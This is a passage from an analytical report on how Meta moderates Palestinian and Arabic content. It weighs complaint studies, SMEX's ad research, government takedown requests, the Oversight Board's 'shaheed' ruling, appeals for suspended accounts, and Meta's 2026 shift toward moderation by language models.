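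Cristiano's study, which 7amleh published in June 2026, is the largest of these collections. Cristiano, a researcher at Utrecht University, analysed 3,520 complaints that Facebook and Instagram users sent to 7amleh between January 2021 and December 2025. About 45 percent dated from after 7 October 2023. A third concerned suspended accounts, and a quarter concerned removed posts. The team could identify, sometimes by inference, which rule Meta had applied for only 1,144 of the complaints. In 57 percent of those, it was the dangerous organisations policy.

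That policy's share of the cases with a known rule fell from 63 to 48 percent after 7 October. The share for graphic content rose from 3 to 8 percent, which fits the lower threshold that Meta described to the Oversight Board, but these percentages represent only 24 and 37 cases.

Cristiano found that Meta admitted to 14 mistaken removals before 7 October and 248 afterwards, and concluded that its moderation had become less accurate. That may be true, but the increase could also mean that Meta had become more willing to answer 7amleh or admit mistakes. The study's figures for restored posts and accounts are also confusing. It gives a total of 926, but elsewhere counts 17 before 7 October and 330 afterwards, which may refer to a smaller set of cases.

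The study has other limits. Only 620 complaints included a screenshot of the post itself, so in most cases the team could not use one to check whether Meta had been right. Cristiano also acknowledges that the sample is not random and cannot show whether Meta is more likely to wrongly moderate Palestinian posts than other posts. Kishtwari (2026), in *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds*, wrote that the research had "confirmed" systematic removal, but complaints cannot confirm this.

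Magdy and colleagues asked ten Arab annotators to judge deleted posts, a method that could help estimate Meta's error rate, although these posts predate the Gaza war. At least seven annotators found no violation in 53 percent of the posts, and at least seven found one in 33 percent. They were split on the rest. Even careful readers applying the same rules will therefore disagree about some posts, and any error rate for Meta would depend on how it counted these. The researchers also posted ten of the deleted texts from a new Facebook account, which Facebook banned the next day. This suggests that the posts triggered Facebook's systems and that the original removals weren't all chance mistakes.

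Measuring an error rate would require random samples of the posts Meta removed and the posts it left up, judged by people who know the dialect and haven't been told what Meta decided. Only Meta can draw those samples, because only Meta knows how many posts it acted on in each language and place, what score each one received, which threshold applied that day, and whether software or a person made the decision.

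### Reduced reach

Complaints are an even poorer guide to reduced reach, because users often do not know that fewer people are seeing their posts. Cristiano counted two complaints of shadow-banning before 7 October and 56 after. The BBC instead compared engagement (reactions such as likes and comments) on Palestinian and Israeli news pages. Engagement with the Palestinian pages fell significantly while engagement outside Palestine grew, according to The Canary, a partisan British news site.

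The growth elsewhere makes it unlikely that people had simply lost interest in the war. However, many followers of Palestinian pages were living through it and could not like posts when they had no power or connection. Global Voices reported three total communications blackouts in Gaza by early November 2023, one of which cut off 2.3 million people for 36 hours. Figures on how often Meta's software showed these pages' posts to followers outside Gaza would help to separate the effect of the blackouts from that of the software, since the blackouts could not explain a drop there. Engagement figures alone are not enough because they record how people reacted to a post, not how many saw it.

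### SMEX's study of political ads

Outsiders have more data on advertising, because Meta keeps a public library of political ads that includes ones it has removed. SMEX had received many reports of unjustified removals of pro-Palestinian ads in 2023 and 2024. It was also alarmed by ads from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that asked people in Beirut for information. For SMEX's *When Transparency Fails* (2025), researchers collected more than 4,500 ads from three periods: 16–21 October 2023, 7–21 May 2024 and 5–10 August 2024. All were in English, ran in the United States and had an estimated audience of over a million.

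SMEX classified the ads as pro-Palestinian or pro-Israeli. Among the ads Meta removed, the pro-Palestinian ones came down sooner, often on the day they appeared, so the pro-Israeli ones got more views. SMEX also found the same ad removed from one page and still running on another.

Most removals happened because an ad lacked a proper label, not because of what it said. Meta requires political advertisers to verify their identity and attach a label saying who paid. The labeling rule may explain why Meta removed one copy of an ad but not another. It also means that the software that identifies political ads matters most here. SMEX cites a 2024 study by Paul Bouchaud of ads in 16 EU countries, which put that software's false-positive rate at 60 percent and its false-negative rate at 95.2 percent. With error rates that high, the time before removal could depend a good deal on luck or on who reported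 the ad.

Many of the pro-Palestinian ads came from aid organisations and UN bodies, while media companies and advocacy groups ran most of the pro-Israeli ones. If one group mislabelled its ads more often, or drew more reports from users, Meta could remove its ads sooner without being biased. SMEX could not test this, because Meta does not disclose which rule a removed ad broke. Democracy Now, which SMEX classed as pro-Palestinian, and the pro-Israeli Jewish News Syndicate each lost several ads under equally vague explanations.

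SMEX's claim that Meta left misinformation in pro-Israeli ads online depends partly on SMEX's broad definition of misinformation, which included opinions presented as facts and any ad that equated Hamas with the Islamic State. Meta's rules require it to remove false claims only when they risk imminent physical harm or interfere with political processes. Another apparent double standard comes from the rules themselves. By August 2024 Meta allowed users to express hope for violence against groups it had designated as terrorist, so an ad that wished violence on Hamas could be within the rules.

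SMEX chose American ads in English because it expected Meta's enforcement to be most consistent there. That was a sensible way to separate bias from language problems, but it means the study cannot show how software handles Arabic. SMEX also cites the 25 percent threshold as a reason to suspect unfair removal of ads, though that change applied to comments from the Palestinian territories. SMEX did find faster removals among these ads, which would justify an investigation using Meta's internal records. It cautions that the missing explanations may have made its estimate of over- and under-enforcement inaccurate.

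### Requests from the Israeli government

Governments can also prompt removals. According to Global Voices, Israeli officials said on 2 November 2023 that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had acted on 92 percent of their removal requests. SMEX cites a Forbes report from the same month that put Meta's compliance at 91 percent. On 22 November, Human Rights Watch asked Israel's Cyber Unit about its requests and the reasons for them, and had received no answer when it published its report a month later.

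7amleh's *Meta must end the systematic censorship of Palestinian content globally* describes data leaked in 2025 about how Meta handles these requests. According to 7amleh, human moderators normally check requests from governments, but Meta made an exception for Israel and let AI review and act on its requests. 7amleh also says that the removed posts "fed into Meta's automated enforcement systems", which then removed similar posts without human review.

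This may mean that Meta trained its classifiers on posts it removed at Israel's request, as people often conclude, or that it added those posts to its media banks. These banks hold videos and images that Meta's staff have judged to break the rules, and software automatically removes matching copies. The Oversight Board's decision confirms that Meta used such banks during the war. If a post removed at Israel's request entered a bank, the software would remove every copy of it, but not different posts on the same subject. If Meta used the post to train a classifier, the classifier might give higher scores to anything similar, including posts by people Israel had never reported, and restoring the original post would not undo that.

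7amleh is reporting second-hand and campaigns against Meta on this issue, so the claim about training needs confirmation from the leaked documents or from Meta. Facebook's 2021 denial that it removed posts solely under Israeli pressure does not settle the claim. Even if reviewers applied Meta's own rules to every request, Israel would still influence the software by choosing which posts Meta examined and learned from.

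## What SMEX asked Meta to change, and what changed

After 2021 SMEX took many of its demands to the Oversight Board, which invites public comments before it rules. It also kept campaigning in public. In mid-March 2024 it published a press release that renewed the Stop Silencing Palestine campaign and announced that digital rights groups had brought a top Meta executive "to the table". The clearest change came less than two weeks later, when the Board advised Meta on a single Arabic word.

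### The rule on "shaheed"

The usual English translation of "shaheed" is "martyr", but Arabic speakers use the word more broadly, for people who die performing a religious duty, serving their country, or in an attack, an accident or a natural disaster. It is also a first name and a surname. The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* cites, for example, the New Zealand government's use of the plural, *shuhada*, for the victims of the Christchurch shooting.

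Meta's rule on the word "shaheed" is part of its dangerous organisations policy. The strictest part of that policy, Tier 1, covers terrorist, hate and criminal groups and their members, and Meta's list includes everyone on the corresponding US government lists. Until December 2023 the policy banned "praise" of anyone in Tier 1. Since then it has banned "glorification" and also "unclear references", which are posts that mention a listed person without making the user's intent clear. Under both versions Meta treated "shaheed" as a violation whenever it referred to a listed person. Users may normally report on, neutrally discuss or condemn such people, but Meta did not apply those exceptions to this word. Each removal also brought a severe strike, which leads to suspension sooner than an ordinary one.

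Meta told the Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The word is very common, the list of people the rule applied to is long, and the rule ignored what a post was about. If a resident complained about the state of a road named after a listed "shaheed", the rule required Meta to remove the complaint, and better software would only have found more posts like it.

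The rule also made reviewers more likely to wrongly remove posts about people who were not on the list. A family might call a relative killed in a terrorist attack "shaheed" and condemn the attackers by name. That post broke no rule, but a hurried reviewer could easily remove it because it contained both the word and a listed name. A classifier trained on such decisions would probably learn to associate the word itself with violations.

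Meta began reviewing the rule in 2020 but could not agree on a replacement. In February 2023 it asked the Board for advice, admitting that it "may be over-enforcing on significant amounts of speech". SMEX was among those who sent comments, and asked Meta to stop using automation on the word altogether, publish the list of dangerous organisations, and spend more on automated systems for languages other than English.

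### The Board's advice and Meta's reply

On 26 March 2024 the Board advised Meta to stop presuming that the word was praise. Meta should remove a post calling a listed person "shaheed" only if the post broke the policy in some other way or contained one of three signals of violence:

- a picture of a weapon
- a statement of intent to use or carry a weapon, or a call to do so
- a reference to an event that Meta has designated, such as a terrorist attack

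Even then, Meta should leave up news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation. Meta had proposed six signals, including military language and references to looting or arson, which the Board considered too broad.

Suppose the woman in Nablus had called her cousin "shaheed" in her caption, and he had belonged to the armed group whose flag hung behind the coffin. Meta would have removed the photograph for that word alone under the old rule, but not under the Board's version. If a mourner in the picture were holding a rifle, though, the Board's version would let the post stay up only if the reviewer or the software recognized it as reporting or neutral discussion.

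A minority of the Board disagreed. Some members wanted to keep the ban because terrorist groups use the word to glorify killers, which can help them recruit. Others thought there was too little data on real-world harm or wrongful removals to justify loosening the rule.

SMEX (2024) welcomed the opinion the next day and called on Meta to publish a complete list of banned words. In its first response, Meta promised to study the main recommendation. On 27 June SMEX called that response vague and accused Meta of ignoring the Board's questions about thresholds for automated removal.

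The charge of vagueness was soon out of date. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) explains that the company tested the three signals on real posts and agreed on 2 July to adopt them. The complaint about thresholds still stands. The Board had asked Meta to explain how it decides which scores lead to removal, human review or no action. Meta replied that its website already explained how classifiers work, and counted the recommendation as one it was implementing in full. It named three factors that determine which posts people review first (severity, virality and likelihood of a violation), but gave no thresholds and did not explain how it sets them.

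The Board also wanted figures that would show how well a threshold works. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break a rule, and recall is the share of all rule-breaking posts that the software flags. In the invented example of the 10,000 comments, the 80 percent threshold has a precision of 90 percent and a recall of 30 percent. At the 25 percent threshold, precision falls to 50 percent and recall rises to 83 percent. Outsiders could use such figures for Arabic and Hebrew to compare how Meta treats the two languages. Meta said it had begun measuring accuracy for separate kinds of violation within the policy, but that it did not intend to share the results by language or region.

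The Board's data team later tried to measure the new rule's effect. It found 19.5 percent more daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views, according to Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025). The increase is consistent with a looser rule, but news events also affect how often people write about the dead, and the figure excludes ordinary users' posts that reach a few hundred people.

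In a March 2026 progress report, Meta said it had changed its internal guidance on "shaheed" but was still finalizing the public text. Well over a year after Meta accepted the advice, users still had no official wording explaining that Meta could remove a post because of a rifle in the background.

### The case for stricter enforcement

CyberWell, an organisation that monitors antisemitism online, opposed the change. Its *Shaheed* (2024) accepts that the word has legitimate uses, but argues that people often use it to celebrate killers. CyberWell's analysts had examined 300 live Facebook posts that contained the word and had already been flagged as probably antisemitic. They reported that posts praising listed people were easy to find despite the ban. Later examples included tributes to Saleh al-Arouri, a founding commander of Hamas's armed wing. CyberWell wanted Meta to keep the ban and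 put more resources into enforcing it.

A sample chosen this way can show that Meta missed posts that broke its rules, but not what share of all posts containing "shaheed" praise violence, because the flag had already selected the hostile ones. It also cannot show how many innocent posts Meta removed, since those were no longer on Facebook. The posts stayed up while the strict rule was in force, so they are better evidence of poor enforcement than of a rule that was too weak.

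CyberWell identified one possible gap in the rule, which might not cover attackers with no link to a listed group. Meta also lists the perpetrators of attacks it designates, so the size of this gap depends on which attacks Meta designates.

The Board's own sample has the opposite weakness, because it includes only posts that Meta had left up. After 7 October 2023, the Board commissioned a review of more than 12,000 public posts containing "shaheed". Nearly all described Palestinian casualties, and only two supported Hamas. But Meta was removing posts that called Hamas members "shaheed", so the review is weak evidence that supportive use was rare, though it is good evidence that innocent use was very common.

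### Protecting speech and removing incitement

The Board took a similar approach to "from the river to the sea", a slogan that many Palestinians, their supporters and Hamas use. In September 2024 it ruled that the phrase alone did not break Meta's rules, and upheld Meta's decisions to leave up three Facebook posts. A minority wanted Meta to presume that ambiguous uses endorsed Hamas. SMEX, whose comment the Board cited three times, quoted Najem calling the decision "a great step towards protecting political speech in times of conflict". He added that Meta still had to "address the systemic problem with content moderation of Arabic content". The ruling did little about that problem, since the slogan in all three posts was in English and Meta had not removed any of them.

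SMEX does not want Meta to loosen all of its moderation. In January 2025 Meta ended its use of outside fact-checkers in the United States and relaxed its rules on discussing gender and immigration. SMEX's Dionysia Peppa criticized the changes within two days, and SMEX later argued that they exposed migrants and LGBTQ people to more hate speech.

In a 2025 comment on Syria, SMEX asked Meta to restore two posts it had removed, arguing that they were news. The posts shared speeches that rebel leaders made as their forces advanced on Damascus in late 2024. SMEX also asked Meta to get better at finding coded incitement against minorities such as the Druze and Alawites, including slurs, insulting emojis and references to the places where they live.

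These aims conflict if Meta pursues them with one classifier and one threshold. The name of Sweida, a city near Druze areas that came under attack, appears both in calls for violence and in reports of it. Software that treats the name as suspicious will flag more of both. SMEX's Help Desk described this kind of failure in Syria, where Meta repeatedly suspended women and activists who reported on attacks but left up accounts that incited the attacks.

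Meta could reduce both errors with a more accurate classifier, which would need examples labelled by people who know the local slurs and dialects. SMEX asked for something close to this when it urged Meta to work with affected communities. Meta could also use software to find suspect posts but leave the decision to people, as the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and EFF proposed for "shaheed". Incitement would then stay up longer, as it would under SMEX's 2021 demand for human review. Changing the rule can also help, because the three signals allow Meta to keep removing many of the most threatening uses of "shaheed" without removing the complaint about the road.

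SMEX's position on automation is less clear. In the same submission, it asked Meta to stop all automated moderation of the word "shaheed" and to invest in better software for languages like Arabic. The requests are consistent if the first is a temporary measure. The Board rejected a general move away from automation because it considered algorithms necessary at Meta's scale.

### Suspended accounts and appeals

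When the Board took its first case about a permanently disabled account, SMEX sent it figures from the Help Desk. In 2025, 74 percent of tickets concerned content moderation, suspended accounts or suspended activities. Over 53 percent of reports concerned Instagram and 22 percent Facebook. Several users could not open the Instagram page that lists their violations, so they did not know what they had done or how to appeal.

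These figures count complaints, so they do not show how many suspensions were wrong, and SMEX did not separate Palestinian or Arabic cases from the rest. The requests Meta left unanswered are more informative. SMEX belongs to Meta's Trusted Partner program, which gives selected groups a channel for reporting urgent cases. Meta claimed in its 2024 human rights report that it was answering partners faster, but SMEX said that Meta did not reply to a number of its requests in 2025 and that some accounts stayed suspended indefinitely.

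The case illustrated SMEX's complaint poorly. Meta had disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after it posted pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June, the Oversight Board upheld the ban but criticized how Meta handles such decisions. Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued guiding principles for the industry rather than formal recommendations to Meta. The principles overlap with much of what SMEX had requested.

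| SMEX's request | The Board's principles |
|---|---|
| State in each policy whether a violation can cost a user the account | Agreed that companies should explain this clearly |
| Notify users of every restriction, with reasons and a way to appeal | Agreed, and added that users should learn of any government request and the role of automation |
| Guarantee at least one human review on appeal, whatever the violation | Give priority to human review "in edge cases" |
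| Have a different person review the appeal | Do not run an appeal through the same automated process again |
| Follow a UN report on online hate speech, including on publishing human rights impact assessments | No equivalent |

The main difference is over human review. If software decides which cases are borderline, a person may never see the errors to which it assigns high confidence. This happened with the video from al-Shifa hospital, when Meta's system rejected the appeal because of a high score. SMEX's version would prevent this but cost more. Many of the more than 750 people who commented on the case complained of decisions with no apparent human involvement, and some said that Meta rejected their appeals within moments.

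The Board also found that Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, and only stops them from livestreaming before it permanently disables them. This matters for SMEX's users because most of their reports concern Instagram. SMEX had asked for milder penalties before permanent bans, and the Board agreed. Meta welcomed the ruling and said it would review the Board's proposals, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

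### The main demands in late 2026

Meta refused to publish its list of dangerous organisations, arguing that doing so could endanger its staff and make the policy less effective. Some groups have sued after discovering that they were on the list. Meta also refused to publish the number of entries in each tier, saying that without the full list the totals would be "data without meaning". SMEX objected that Meta is the one withholding the list. In March 2026 Meta still planned to link to two of the US lists it draws on, which would help users identify many of the names but not those Meta adds itself.

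**Meta refused to publish its list of banned words.** It has promised to publish its rule on "shaheed", but not the other terms it restricts. Such lists do exist, as Meta confirmed in the account case that an anti-gay term was on its internal list of slurs.

In practice, Meta has refused SMEX's request to disclose its thresholds for automated removal. Meta counts its general description of classifiers as full compliance, but the public knows of the 25 percent threshold for Palestinian comments only because the Wall Street Journal obtained internal documents.

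Meta has partly met SMEX's demand for data on government requests. It now publishes figures for European Union countries, including requests to remove posts under Meta's own rules, and a separate report on Türkiye. Meta declared this work complete in March 2026, but did not offer equivalent figures for Israel, whose Cyber Unit was the subject of SMEX's 2021 demand. A separate recommendation that Meta check its handling of government requests for bias was still under assessment.

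**SMEX asked for human appeals, and Meta has partly met this request.** Meta lets many users appeal, and people review some of those appeals. But Meta does not guarantee a human appeal in every case, and SMEX quotes a help page on which Meta says it cannot restore accounts disabled for severe violations.

Overall, Meta has been more willing to change a rule than to release information that would let outsiders check how it applies the rule.

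### More moderation by AI

Meta announced on 19 March 2026 that it would rely less on outside moderation firms and more on advanced AI. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to RTÉ, Meta said people would still review content and that AI "doesn't replace human judgment". People would also keep a large role in account appeals, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*.

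By June, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review, according to a Financial Times report summarized in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta aimed to have them handle nine in ten requests for certain types of content by the end of 2026. In Meta's internal tests, the models made 13 percent fewer errors than people and found 10 percent more violations. Some employees thought the rollout was too fast. They said that the models had blocked or hidden harmless posts and that Meta lacked good ways to measure the models' performance. Meta rejected the criticism.

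Language models may well handle dialect and context better than the older classifiers, which would help with SMEX's complaint. But an average across all languages cannot show whether they do. Suppose people make 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, 10 of them on Arabic posts. If a model makes 20 errors on Arabic posts and 67 on the others in the same decisions, total errors fall by 13 percent while errors on Arabic posts double. The Board made the same point about "shaheed" in 2024, warning that systems that do well on average can do badly on particular kinds of content.

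Meta also trained the models partly on decisions people had made in appeals. These are probably better examples than first decisions, since someone has looked at the post again. They can still be wrong, as the second review of the Al Jazeera post was, and the model may repeat the mistake when it handles appeals.
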